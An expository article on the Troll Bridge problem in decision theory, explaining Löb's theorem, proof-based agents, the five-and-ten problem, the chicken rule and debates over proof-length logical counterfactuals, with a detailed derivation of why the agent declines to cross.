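# The Troll Bridge problem: agents that decide by proof, and why ordinary reinforcement learners do not face it

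## The bridge, the troll and the logic behind them

Troll Bridge is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions. It tests the reasoning used in one branch of the field, where the agent is a computer program that has access to its own source code and works out the results of its actions by reasoning about itself as part of the world.

A traveller can cross a stream by bridge or by wading. A troll will blow up the bridge, with the traveller on it, if the traveller crosses "for a dumb reason". Crossing the bridge safely is worth +10, wading is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. If the traveller assigns probability p to the explosion, the expected value of crossing the bridge is 10 − 20p, so the traveller should cross it whenever p is below one half.

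In the first version of the problem, the agent is a program that reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and "a dumb reason" means an inconsistent logic. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. This trigger makes sense because an inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof in it would give the agent no reason to cross. Nobody has found a contradiction in PA, and almost no mathematicians expect one. If PA is consistent, the bridge holds and any agent that crosses gets +10.

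Once the agent is on the bridge, the troll's response depends only on whether PA is consistent, which is a mathematical fact that no agent's behaviour can alter. People sometimes misread the trigger as a penalty for any agent that PA proves will cross. But PA easily proves that a program whose only line is "cross" will cross, and the bridge still holds, so the program gets +10.

The standard account is Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong. Demski credits Sam Eisenstat with all of the results and most of the informal remarks around them. He thinks the story of the bridge came from "Tsvi", but is not sure. The mathematics is older than the story. Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* (2015) used an agent and a universe with much the same structure, but no bridge or troll, to argue against a proposed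 theory of counterfactuals.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

A proof in PA is a finite string of symbols, and a fixed code can turn any such string into a number. Whether a given number codes a proof of a given statement is a matter of mechanical checking, and the language of arithmetic is rich enough to express the check. So "some number codes a proof of X in PA" is itself a statement of arithmetic. The usual shorthand for it is □X. With ⊥ for a fixed contradiction, say "0 is not equal to 0", □⊥ states that PA is inconsistent and ¬□⊥ states that it is consistent. Programs yield to the same coding, which is why PA can prove theorems about what an agent does and what it earns. The utility U at the bridge is then:

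- U = −10 if the agent crosses and □⊥
- U = +10 if the agent crosses and ¬□⊥
- U = 0 if the agent does not cross

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* lists three facts about □ that carry nearly all the arguments in this area:

1. If PA proves X, then PA proves □X.
2. PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y), since a proof of X → Y and a proof of X join into a proof of Y.
3. PA proves □X → □□X, which is the first fact turned into a theorem of PA.

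PA does not in general prove a fourth principle, □X → X (if X is provable, then X), although anyone who trusts PA believes it for every X. For example, when X is ⊥, the principle becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove ¬□⊥ if it is consistent.

Gödel constructed a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to ¬□G, so G in effect states that PA cannot prove it. If PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and PA can prove this conditional itself: ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G, and hence G. Since PA proves □A whenever it proves A, it would then prove □G as well, and so be inconsistent. The same argument works for PA with a further axiom added. So if PA is consistent, it never proves that the troll's condition, □⊥, is false. It even stays consistent when □⊥ is added as an axiom, although □⊥ is a false statement about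 PA's proofs.

Löb's theorem extends the point from ⊥ to every statement. **If PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.** So PA proves "if X is provable, then X" only when X is already a theorem. To derive this from Gödel's theorem, suppose PA proves □X → X, and consider PA + ¬X, which is PA with the negation of X added as an axiom.

1. PA + ¬X proves □X → X, because PA does. It also proves ¬X. So it proves ¬□X, the statement that PA does not prove X.
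2. PA + ¬X could be inconsistent only if PA proved X, since deriving a contradiction from ¬X amounts to proving X. This is elementary enough for PA to prove it. So PA + ¬X gets from ¬□X to its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.
4. So PA + ¬X is inconsistent, and therefore PA proves X.

The theorem also has a direct proof, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares to Curry's paradox. In the paradox, the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" appears to establish that Santa Claus exists. Replacing "true" with "provable" makes the argument valid, provided that □X → X has already been proved for the conclusion X. The theorem feels circular, but it is valid. PA can also carry out the whole argument about itself, so Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey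 of the difficulties of an agent that is part of its own environment, write the theorem as a single formula: □(□X → X) → □X.

A Löbian argument is a proof of X that works by showing that X would follow from its own provability. Such arguments affect programs that act on what PA proves, sometimes for the better. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can read one another's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it might seem that they could also both defect, since each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. Let X be "FairBot cooperates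 with FairBot". FairBot's code makes □X → X provable, so by Löb's theorem X is provable too, and both programs find the proof.

### Choosing an action by proof

An agent can use the same machinery to make all its decisions. The agent's program is A, and U is the program that computes the resulting utility, which contains A. For each action a, the agent looks for a proof in PA of a statement of the form "if A does a, then U = u", for some number u. It then takes the action with the highest u. A program can refer to its own source code in this way through a technique called quining.

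Slepnev (2011) described such an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, based on an idea he shared with Vladimir Nesov. UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent choose the output of its own algorithm, wherever in the world that algorithm runs. The oracle is an imaginary device, impossible on any real computer, that can determine whether PA proves any given statement. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, accept the oracle because they aim to define the best choice, not to provide a practical algorithm.

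Slepnev's example shows why deciding by proof is attractive. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take both of two boxes or only the second. The first box always holds 1,000. The second holds 1,000,000 if a predictor has foreseen that the agent will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Slepnev's predictor simply runs the agent's code. PA proves from the code of U alone that "if A takes one box, U = 1,000,000" and "if A takes both, U = 1,000". An agent that acts on these theorems therefore takes one box and gets the million. It does not need to be told that the predictor contains a copy of it, because it finds the connection by searching for proofs.

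The problem comes from how PA treats "if". In PA, "X → Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. The program A takes exactly one action, so "A does a" is false for every other action a. If PA proves that A does not do a, then it also proves "if A does a, then U = u" for every number u, which makes the utility assigned to a meaningless.

### The five-and-ten problem

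In the standard illustration, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant write this as two short programs, one for the universe and one for the agent. The universe returns 5 if the agent takes the $5 and 10 if it takes the $10. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form "if A takes 5 then U = x, and if A takes 10 then U = y", with x greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. An agent that searches for long enough always takes the $5, even though the universe is so simple that one would expect it to find no such proof.

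Let P be the statement "if A takes 5 then U = 5, and if A takes 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P, with a proof that the agent's search will reach.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half has a false "if" part and is true as well. Hence P.
4. Steps 1 to 3 only trace the two programs, and PA can trace them too. So PA proves □P → P.
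5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

(An agent with a limited search needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Such versions exist.)

The proof of P is a *spurious proof*, meaning a valid proof that an action has a bad result, which is valid only because the agent does not take the action. PA proves both "if A takes 10, U = 0" and "if A takes 10, U = 10". These do not contradict each other, because together they amount to the true statement that A does not take the $10. A longer search would not help, since it would still contain the spurious proof. And because the agent never takes the $10, it never sees the payment that would have shown how odd its comparison was.

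A fair objection is that the example looks rigged, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and takes the $10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant concede this and consider an agent that treats the two bills alike, comparing whatever proofs it finds first. Its choice then depends on the order of the search. If it searches short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the proofs of the true payoffs are very short here. But if the universe is replaced by an equivalent program that is harder to predict, those proofs get longer while the spurious one hardly does.

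Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traces the danger more exactly to what the agent can prove about its own search. Suppose PA proves that A takes the $5. Then it also proves that A does not take the $10, and therefore that "if A takes 10, U = 0". If the agent's search is sure to reach that proof before any proof of "if A takes 10, U = 10", the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. If PA can prove that the search runs in this order, it can follow this reasoning, and Löb's theorem again implies that PA proves A takes the $5. Without some such restriction on the search order, the same reasoning would also prove that A takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

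### The chicken rule

Nesov's remedy was to add a first step to the agent's algorithm. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes that action at once. Slepnev's algorithm starts with this step, called "playing chicken with the universe."

In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves "if A takes 10, U = 10" from the universe's code. Suppose it also proved the spurious "if A takes 10, U = 0". Together, these prove that A does not take the $10. The first clause would then make the agent take it (assuming the rule checks the $10 before the $5), so PA would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, there is no spurious proof. The search finds 5 for the $5 and 10 for the $10, and the agent takes the $10. The Löbian argument for P also breaks down. Its second step was that the agent, having proved P, takes the $5. With the chicken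 rule in place, a proof of P makes the agent take the $10 and receive 10, so P is false. PA now proves □P → ¬P, rather than the □P → P that Löb's theorem requires.

The argument assumes soundness, which is stronger than consistency. Slepnev first wrote that a proof of "A does not do a" would make the system inconsistent, then corrected this to "unsound" after a reader pointed out the mistake.

Benson-Tilsen acknowledges a drawback of the chicken rule. The agent protects itself by making its own choice unprovable, which looks like deliberate sabotage of its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. Yet he also proves that, for the simple agents he studies, which can predict the order of their own search, only one search order guarantees the best available result in every universe. For each action, the agent must first look for a proof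 that the action yields the highest possible outcome, which is another form of the chicken rule.

Soares and Fallenstein's version of the agent shows why. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that PA proves leads to the outcome under consideration. It has no separate clause about proofs that the agent will not take an action. Suppose PA proved that the agent does not take the $5. Then PA would also prove "if A takes 5, U = 10", since anything follows from a false "if" part, and an agent that considers the $5 first would take it. A proof that the agent avoids an action therefore makes that action look as good as possible. Demski uses this design in the Troll Bridge problem, describes it as an agent that takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility, and calls it proof-based decision theory. Older writings call it modal UDT, or MUDT,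 because □ is a modal operator. It handles the five-and-ten problem correctly, so the ordinary spurious proof cannot explain its behaviour at the bridge.

### Counterfactuals, evidence and causes

All these agents are looking for a counterfactual, a statement of what would happen if the agent did something, whether or not it does it. When the agent is a fixed program, its code rules out any action it does not take, so the "if" part of a statement about that action is logically impossible. Such a statement, for example about what U would be if a program that outputs 10 were to output 5, is a *logical counterfactual*. The arrow of PA is one attempt to capture these statements, and the five-and-ten problem shows how badly it can fail. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals.

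Two older theories answer the question with probabilities. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) judges an action by its conditional expected utility, which is the utility the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) judges an action by a separate notion of what the action would bring about. In the usual formal version, the agent takes a causal diagram of the situation, cuts the links that lead into its action, sets the action by hand, and follows the effects forward. Other notions of "bringing about" can replace physical causation.

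The two theories recommend different actions when an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. An EDT agent expects 2 on learning that it cooperates and 1 on learning that it defects, so it cooperates. A CDT agent holds fixed the probability p that the copy cooperates, because its own move does not cause the copy's. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so it defects.

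EDT has a problem similar to the one with proofs. If the agent is certain that it will not take an action, the action has probability 0, and computing the conditional expectation requires dividing by zero. Giving the action a small probability avoids this but does not make the answer sensible. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. Conditional on taking that action, the agent expects its circuits to be damaged, so the best action can look bad.

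*Exploration* is a different way out. The agent sometimes tries an action that does not look best, in order to learn about it. In the common form, epsilon-exploration, it does so at random with some small probability ε. No action then has probability 0, and over many rounds the agent comes to base its estimates on what has happened to it. Demski and Garrabrant caution that the agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, or it may treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about the rest. They also caution that a random trial shows what follows when the agent takes an action unpredictably, which can differ from what follows when it takes that action as a policy. For example, a would-be security guard who steals at random one day in a thousand may well get away with it, but an employer who can read character will not hire one who steals as a matter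 of policy.

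## The first version: a counterexample to counterfactuals based on proof length

The five-and-ten problem leaves open which theorems of the form "if A does a, then U = u" state what would really happen if A did a. Scott Garrabrant suggested an answer in May 2015, at a decision theory workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. He thought the length of the proofs might separate the good theorems from the bad, and published the idea on 15 May as a conjecture:

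**If the shortest proof of X → Y is much shorter than the shortest proof of X → ¬Y, then Y is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of X.**

The five-and-ten problem shows why the conjecture is appealing. Suppose a slow program ends up taking the $5. PA proves "if A takes 10, U = 10" in a few lines, directly from the universe's code. PA also proves "if A takes 10, U = 0", but only because A does not take the $10, and a direct proof of that has to trace the program's whole run. The shorter proof gives the right answer. Most people at the workshop first felt the conjecture had to be false. After many failed attempts to find a good counterexample, they began to call it the "trolljecture".

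Garrabrant deliberately left three of the conjecture's terms informal. He had no definition of "legitimate counterfactual consequence", and thought that one would solve many open problems in decision theory, so he gave examples instead. In Newcomb's problem, "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", even for an agent that takes only one. "Much shorter" could mean many things, and he proposed reading it as "half as long" until somebody found a counterexample. He also did not say which proof system to use when measuring "the length of the shortest proof". He wanted to rule out cases in which PA has no proof of X → ¬Y but a stronger system has a very short one, and that short proof is the reason for rejecting Y. The conjecture states only a sufficient condition, so it does not cover cases where the two proofs are about equally long.

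### Eisenstat's universe and agent

Eisenstat published his counterexample on 17 July 2015. His agent has two actions, and the universe pays as follows:

- U = 10 if the agent takes action 1 and PA is consistent
- U = 0 if the agent takes action 1 and PA is inconsistent
- U = 5 if the agent takes action 2

The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 10", where A is the agent's action and U is its utility. Otherwise it takes action 2. This is a simplified version of the agent that looks for the highest provable utility. Action 2 obviously gives a utility of 5, so if the agent can't prove that action 1 gives 10, it has no reason to search further.

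*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* first shows that PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 0". The proof adds the negation of this statement to PA and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose that A = 1 and U is not 0. Action 1 pays 0 if PA is inconsistent, so PA is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds. So PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 10".
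3. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so PA also proves A = 1.
4. If PA proved "if A = 1, then U = 0" as well, it would prove both U = 10 and U = 0, and step 1 rules that out. So PA does not prove "if A = 1, then U = 0".
5. To say that PA does not prove this statement is to say that PA plus its denial is consistent. But PA plus its denial is the theory in which steps 1 to 4 took place. So that theory proves its own consistency.
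6. By Gödel's second theorem, the theory is inconsistent. Therefore PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 0".

The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so yields a payoff of 10. The payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. Therefore, if the agent takes action 1, PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0.

The other half of the argument shows that PA does not prove the opposite, "if A = 1, then U is not 0". Eisenstat uses a model of PA, which is a mathematical structure in which all the axioms of PA, and therefore all its theorems, are true. Since PA cannot prove its own consistency, it has models in which □⊥ is true. In such a model every statement counts as provable, so the agent's search succeeds, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. "If A = 1, then U is not 0" is false in that model, so it is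 not a theorem of PA.

PA therefore has a proof that action 1 leads to 0 and no proof that it does not, which satisfies "much shorter" on any definition. According to the conjecture, the agent would have got 0 if it had taken action 1. By the same reasoning, the conjecture also implies that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1. Eisenstat finds both conclusions intuitively wrong, since PA is consistent and action 1 should lead to 10. He allows that someone might be unsure about such a strange counterfactual and give both outcomes some probability, but he argues that even then a theory of counterfactuals should not assign certainty to the less plausible one.

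The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. If its search had succeeded, PA would have proved that the agent takes action 1 and that action 1 yields both 10 and 0.

This failure is worse than the one in the five-and-ten problem, where PA proved that the agent does not take the $10. Here PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1. If it did, it would also prove "if A = 1, then U = 10", and the agent would take action 1. So there are models of PA in which the agent takes action 1, but the statement "PA is inconsistent" is true in all of them. PA's theorem about action 1 describes only those models, and the ordinary natural numbers are not among them.

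The conjecture compares the lengths of two proofs, but here one of the proofs does not exist. Eisenstat therefore limits the agent's search to proofs of at most n symbols. The argument for "if A = 1, then U = 0" still works, and its length grows only as log n, because it has to mention n, which takes about log n symbols, but does not have to carry out the search. PA now also proves "if A = 1, then U = 10", by running the agent to the end and finding that it takes action 2. That proof must be longer than n symbols, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. Doubling n adds a fixed amount to the length of the first proof and doubles the minimum length of the second, so the gap can be made arbitrarily large, and the short proof gives the wrong answer. The long proof is spurious, since it reaches the right answer only by using the fact that the agent does not take action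 1.

Benja Fallenstein pointed to another counterexample. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, or 0 if PA proves that the agent does not take it. The agent searches for proofs from the best payoff down. Suppose PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 0". If the agent takes action 1, it must have found a proof that action 1 pays 10 or 5. Combined with the supposed proof, this proves that the agent does not take action 1, so action 1 pays 0. The statement "if A = 1, then U = 0" therefore follows from its own provability, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, while a program that simply takes action 1 gets 10.

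### Reasoning from the action back to its cause

Some of the workshop's participants had wondered whether a counterfactual is always relative to what somebody knows. On that view, the counterfactual that PA proves might be acceptable. People who know that PA is consistent should say that action 1 would yield 10, but a reasoner confined to PA, who cannot prove PA's consistency, may reach a different answer. Eisenstat doubted this defence. Ignorance would explain the lack of a theorem about what action 1 yields, but PA proves a definite one, as if the agent's choice controlled whether arithmetic is consistent.

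Eisenstat traces the error to step 2 of the proof, which infers from the agent's taking action 1 that the search must have succeeded. He calls this reasoning "causally backwards" because the search causes the action. The inference is logically valid, since if a deterministic program gives a certain output, the conditions that make it do so must have held. But people who ask what would happen if the agent took action 1 do not usually mean to change its reasons for acting, let alone the facts of arithmetic behind those reasons.

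Eisenstat contrasts this with cutting links in a causal diagram. A diagram of his example would have arrows from PA's consistency to the result of the search, and from that result to the action. The payoff would depend on the action and on PA's consistency. Cutting the link between the search and the action, then setting the action to 1, leaves PA consistent, so the payoff is 10. The proof in PA runs backward along the arrows from the action to the search result and on to PA's inconsistency, then forward to a payoff of 0.

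However, nobody knows how to draw such a diagram for mathematical statements in general. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses one decision theory based on graphical models and another based on proof search, and Eisenstat's example shows how much the two can differ. Proofs have no direction of influence. Eisenstat later remarked that it seems absurd for there to be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. One can always put the agent's decision first and let everything else depend on it, but he pointed out that this fails on his example because it treats whatever provably follows from the action as an effect of it.

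In *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds*, Garrabrant works out what any causal diagram of this kind would require. Suppose each sentence has a "correct" counterfactual world, the set of sentences that would hold if it were true. He proves that an acyclic diagram can generate these worlds if and only if they contain no non-trivial cycle. The simplest such cycle is a pair of sentences that are counterfactual consequences of each other but lead to different worlds. A single convincing example would therefore rule out every acyclic diagram, but Garrabrant leaves open whether one exists.

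The usual formal tests for causal counterfactuals do not detect the problem either. *Provability Counterfactuals vs Three* (2015), a blog post that grew out of the May workshop, takes three axioms that David Galles and Judea Pearl proposed for causal models and translates "if x, then y would hold" as "PA proves x → y". Two of the axioms always hold under this translation: x holds if x is assumed, and adding a consequence of x to the assumption x changes nothing. The third axiom, reversibility, concerns loops. If x and w together lead to y, and x and y together lead to w, then x alone should lead to y. When both premises hold, the conclusion holds only if PA also proves that x implies at least one of y and w. The post's author was unsure whether a failure of reversibility matters, and a reader suggested it might even be desirable, since a causal loop can have more than one stable state.

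Eisenstat's example satisfies all three axioms. Let x be "the agent takes action 1", y be "the payoff is 0" and w be "PA is inconsistent". PA proves that x implies y and that x implies w, so reversibility holds too. So a notion of counterfactual can satisfy these axioms and still get the direction of influence wrong.

### The revised conjecture

Garrabrant's reason for leaving the proof system open suggests a reply to Eisenstat. PA cannot prove that action 1 yields 10, but PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent has a very short proof of it. People reject PA's answer because they believe this axiom. Patrick LaVictoire based a revised conjecture on it in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, after discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop.

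LaVictoire starts from a set of axioms S, which may be inconsistent. Let d(X) be the length of the shortest proof of X from S. The value of X is then

ν(X) = d(¬X) / (d(¬X) + d(X)).

If the shortest proof of X has 100 symbols and the shortest proof of ¬X has 900, the value of X is 0.9. LaVictoire interprets this as something like the probability of X in the world that S describes. An inconsistent S proves everything, but some proofs may be much shorter than others, and the formula depends only on their relative lengths.

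For Eisenstat's example, S consists of PA, the axiom that PA is consistent, and the assumption that A = 1. These contradict one another, since PA proves that if A = 1, then PA is inconsistent. But the proof of U = 10 is very short, because it follows directly from the universe's definition when PA is consistent and the agent takes action 1. The shortest proof of U = 0 that LaVictoire could find uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So U = 10 gets a value near 1 and U = 0 a value near 0, which matches intuition. He conjectured that the method gives the correct counterfactuals for agents and universes of this logical type, provided that S contains enough consistency axioms: that PA is consistent, that PA with this axiom is consistent, and so on. He meant the method for an outside observer and made no claim about an agent that used it to choose its actions.

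If S is inconsistent and its shortest contradiction has length N, every value lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2), so none is exactly 0 or 1. LaVictoire thought this might be an advantage. A mathematician can say a good deal about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because reaching a contradiction takes a long proof, but hardly anything about a world where 1 + 1 = 3. He admitted that naive set theory is an exception, because mathematicians reasoned with its axioms quite coherently until somebody noticed that they lead quickly to Russell's paradox.

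Eisenstat found a counterexample to this conjecture too, or strictly to a stronger form of it that assumes PA is sound as well as consistent. LaVictoire accepted that it defeated his version. The construction, given in the discussion under the post, uses a mathematical statement X such that neither X nor ¬X has a proof shorter than some length L. Action 1 yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA has a proof shorter than L that action 1 yields 10. No such proof exists, so it takes action 2.

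Suppose the agent takes action 1 and PA is sound. Then the agent must have found a proof that action 1 gives U = 10, and since PA is sound, action 1 does give U = 10. This argument is a very short proof, and it is the same whether X is true or false. A proof of U = 0 would have to refute X, which takes at least about L symbols. So U = 10 gets a high value even if X is false and action 1 would really have given U = 0. In the first example, adding axioms made the right answer easy to prove, but the agent's action could still be used to infer what its proof search had found. Here that inference gives the shortest proof, and its conclusion is wrong when X is false. The example works with any X that is hard to settle, and such statements are easy to produce.

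One reader of the post doubted that the answer was wrong. He granted that the inference runs backward from the action, but argued that a theory of counterfactuals needs some inferences of that kind. Suppose two different programs check the same mathematical fact before they act. To infer the second program's action from the first's, one has to reason back from the first action to the fact they share. This is a serious objection to simply forbidding all backward steps, because cooperation between similar programs may depend on such inferences.

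### Proof length in a market

Another weakness of proof length is that equivalent proof systems can give very different lengths for proofs of the same statement, as Garrabrant noted in *An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior*, posted on 3 July 2015. His proposed substitute starts by assuming X and then draws sentences at random, with short ones more likely. It adds each sentence that is true of the natural numbers and consistent with what it already contains. The probability of Y given X is the chance that the finished theory implies Y. Garrabrant expected simple consequences of X to get a high probability, but stressed that this was a guess. For Eisenstat's agent, the result would depend on the order in which sentences are drawn. If the sentence stating that PA is consistent is drawn early, it is added. If enough of PA's other truths are drawn first, they and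 the assumption that the agent takes action 1 together imply that PA is inconsistent, so the procedure has to reject the true sentence that PA is consistent.

A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, builds proof length into a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it finds proofs. A logical inductor works like a market in which simple programs trade shares in statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. Ordinary conditional probabilities are unreliable when the condition is almost certainly false, because the condition's price soon falls to near zero and traders can then distort the probabilities conditional on it for very little money.

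The post therefore defines the value of a statement X under a set of assumptions S. The first attempt divides the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from S and X by the length of the shortest such proof from S alone. If adding X makes the proof much shorter, X gets a low value. But if X has nothing to do with the contradiction in S, X and ¬X both get a value near 1, and their prices could fluctuate forever without any trader profiting. The final definition uses the ratio, with an adjusted denominator, only as an upper limit. It also requires that the values of X and ¬X add up to 1, that statements equivalent by simple logic have equal values, that S has the value 1, and that the value of "X or Y" is at most the sum of the values of X and Y.

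Values of this kind need not be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events happens, and every group of one, two or three of them has the value ½. The values of the four groups of three add up to 2. Under any probability distribution, the prices of these groups add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of them. A trader could therefore always make a profit of 1 from a market whose prices had to be probabilities. The post's author believed that suitable values exist whenever S is not contradictory by simple logic alone, but could not show that the last requirement is compatible with the others.

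The construction gives proof-length counterfactuals a precise meaning, but they still give the wrong answer. Let S contain the assumption that Eisenstat's agent takes action 1, together with the axioms of PA that his proof uses. S is consistent and refutes U = 10. The ratio for U = 10 is therefore a finite length divided by an infinite one, which is 0, the same answer the original conjecture gave.

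## An agent that acts only on proofs

Eisenstat's 2015 agent looked for a single theorem. The agent in *Troll Bridge* checks both actions against the possible payoffs, from the highest down, and acts on the first proof it finds. With A for the agent's program and "stay" for leaving the bridge alone, its code is:

1. If PA proves "if A crosses, U = 10", cross.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves "if A stays, U = 10", stay.
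3. Otherwise, if PA proves "if A crosses, U = 0", cross.
4. Otherwise, if PA proves "if A stays, U = 0", stay.
5. Otherwise, stay.

The fifth line is the default clause. The code has no line for −10 because an agent that can prove staying is worth 0 doesn't need a proof that another action is worth less.

### Deriving the refusal

Let X be the statement "if A crosses, U = −10". The aim is to show that PA proves X. By Löb's theorem, as Bailitis (2024) puts it in a thesis on the theorem, one may assume when proving a sentence that the sentence is provable. So the derivation starts by assuming □X, and PA can carry out all of it.

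1. Assume □X.
2. Assume also that A crosses.
3. The code crosses only on a proof of "if A crosses, U = 10" or of "if A crosses, U = 0". So PA proves one of these.
4. By step 1, PA also proves "if A crosses, U = −10". U cannot have two values, so PA proves that A does not cross.
5. A statement with a false "if" part is true. So PA also proves "if A crosses, U = 10".
6. PA can verify that it has this proof, and the first line of the code makes A cross whenever such a proof exists. So PA proves that A crosses.
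7. PA has now proved that A crosses and that A does not. Hence □⊥.
8. A is on the bridge and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10.
9. Drop the assumption that A crosses. What remains is "if A crosses, U = −10", which is X.
10. Drop the assumption □X. What remains is □X → X, with no assumptions left.
11. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The post skips steps 5 to 7 and goes straight from the two proved payoffs to the inconsistency of PA, "by way of 0=-10 or +10=-10". Two proved payoffs for one action are not enough for a contradiction, since PA proves them in the five-and-ten problem without one. The contradiction at the bridge comes from the agent's code, which makes the agent cross if it finds a proof that it will not cross. A reader who got stuck at this point worked out the missing steps in the discussion under the post.

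Another reader asked how PA can prove anything from the agent's source code without solving the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it ever stops. No program can do this, but a proof about a particular program is still possible. Step 3 needs even less, since it only assumes a particular output and lists the lines of code that could have produced it.

### Where Löb's theorem may be applied

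The published proof makes the two assumptions in the opposite order, first that the agent crosses and then that PA proves X. It drops only the second assumption and applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A reader called Stuart pointed out that this step is not valid in general. Löb's theorem applies only when PA proves □B → B outright. If PA proves only "if H, then □B → B", the theorem does not imply that PA proves "if H, then B".

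To see why, let H be the statement □B → B. Then "if H, then □B → B" is trivial, and PA proves it for every B. If the move were valid, PA would also prove "if □B → B, then B" for every B. When B is ⊥, the condition □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to the consistency of PA, so PA would prove "if PA is consistent, then ⊥". In other words, PA would prove that it is inconsistent, which it does not do if its theorems are true.

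Stuart noted one case in which Löb's theorem still applies under an extra assumption H. Let PA+H be PA with H added as an axiom. If H implies that B is true whenever PA+H proves B, then H implies B, by Löb's theorem for PA+H. He asked whether the proof at the bridge could be patched.

Changing the order is enough to fix the proof. X begins with "if A crosses", so dropping the assumption that A crosses gives X, and no assumption is still open when the theorem is applied at step 11. The published conclusion is therefore correct, although the proof as worded does not establish it.

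### What the agent does

PA proves that if A crosses, U = −10, and it proves from the definition of U that if A stays, U = 0. The first line of the code would still make A cross if PA also proved "if A crosses, U = 10". But U cannot be both 10 and −10, so PA would then prove that A does not cross. PA could also verify that the code makes A cross, so PA would be inconsistent. A proof of "if A crosses, U = 0" would make PA inconsistent in the same way. So if PA is consistent, it proves neither statement, and the agent stays and gets 0.

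If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including "if A crosses, U = 10", so the agent crosses at the first line and the troll blows up the bridge. PA can prove both of these results, and therefore proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent.

As with Eisenstat's agent, PA cannot prove that the agent stays, because by this equivalence it would then prove its own consistency. So the refusal does not rest on an ordinary spurious proof, and the design's protection against such proofs works as intended.

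### How much depends on the code

Stuart's main objection was that the argument seems to depend on arbitrary details of the program. He argued that if the default were "cross" instead of "stay", the agent might cross because it found no proof to act on, rather than because it had proved that crossing yields 10 or 0, so step 3 would fail. He thought step 3 would also fail if the code had extra lines above the default that searched for proofs of −10.

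Demski replied first that if the agent reasons sensibly under only one setting of the default clause, someone has to know in advance which setting to choose, and he saw no way to know that. His second reply was that the troll is supposed to punish an agent that crosses for a dumb reason, so the troll can be changed to fit the agent. His altered troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses by default.

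For the agent above, however, the default makes no difference. PA proves "if A stays, U = 0" in a line or two from the definition of U, so the fourth test succeeds whenever the agent gets that far, and the agent never reaches anything below it. PA can verify this as well. Changing the default to "cross", or adding searches for −10 just above it, therefore has no effect, and step 3 needs no revision. Stuart later proposed a general program that tries every possible payoff and every action before it falls back on a default. He first thought that the Löbian argument failed for this program. Demski answered that an agent that can prove that staying gives U = 0 would cross only if it proved that crossing was at least as good, so the argument works much as before, and Stuart agreed.

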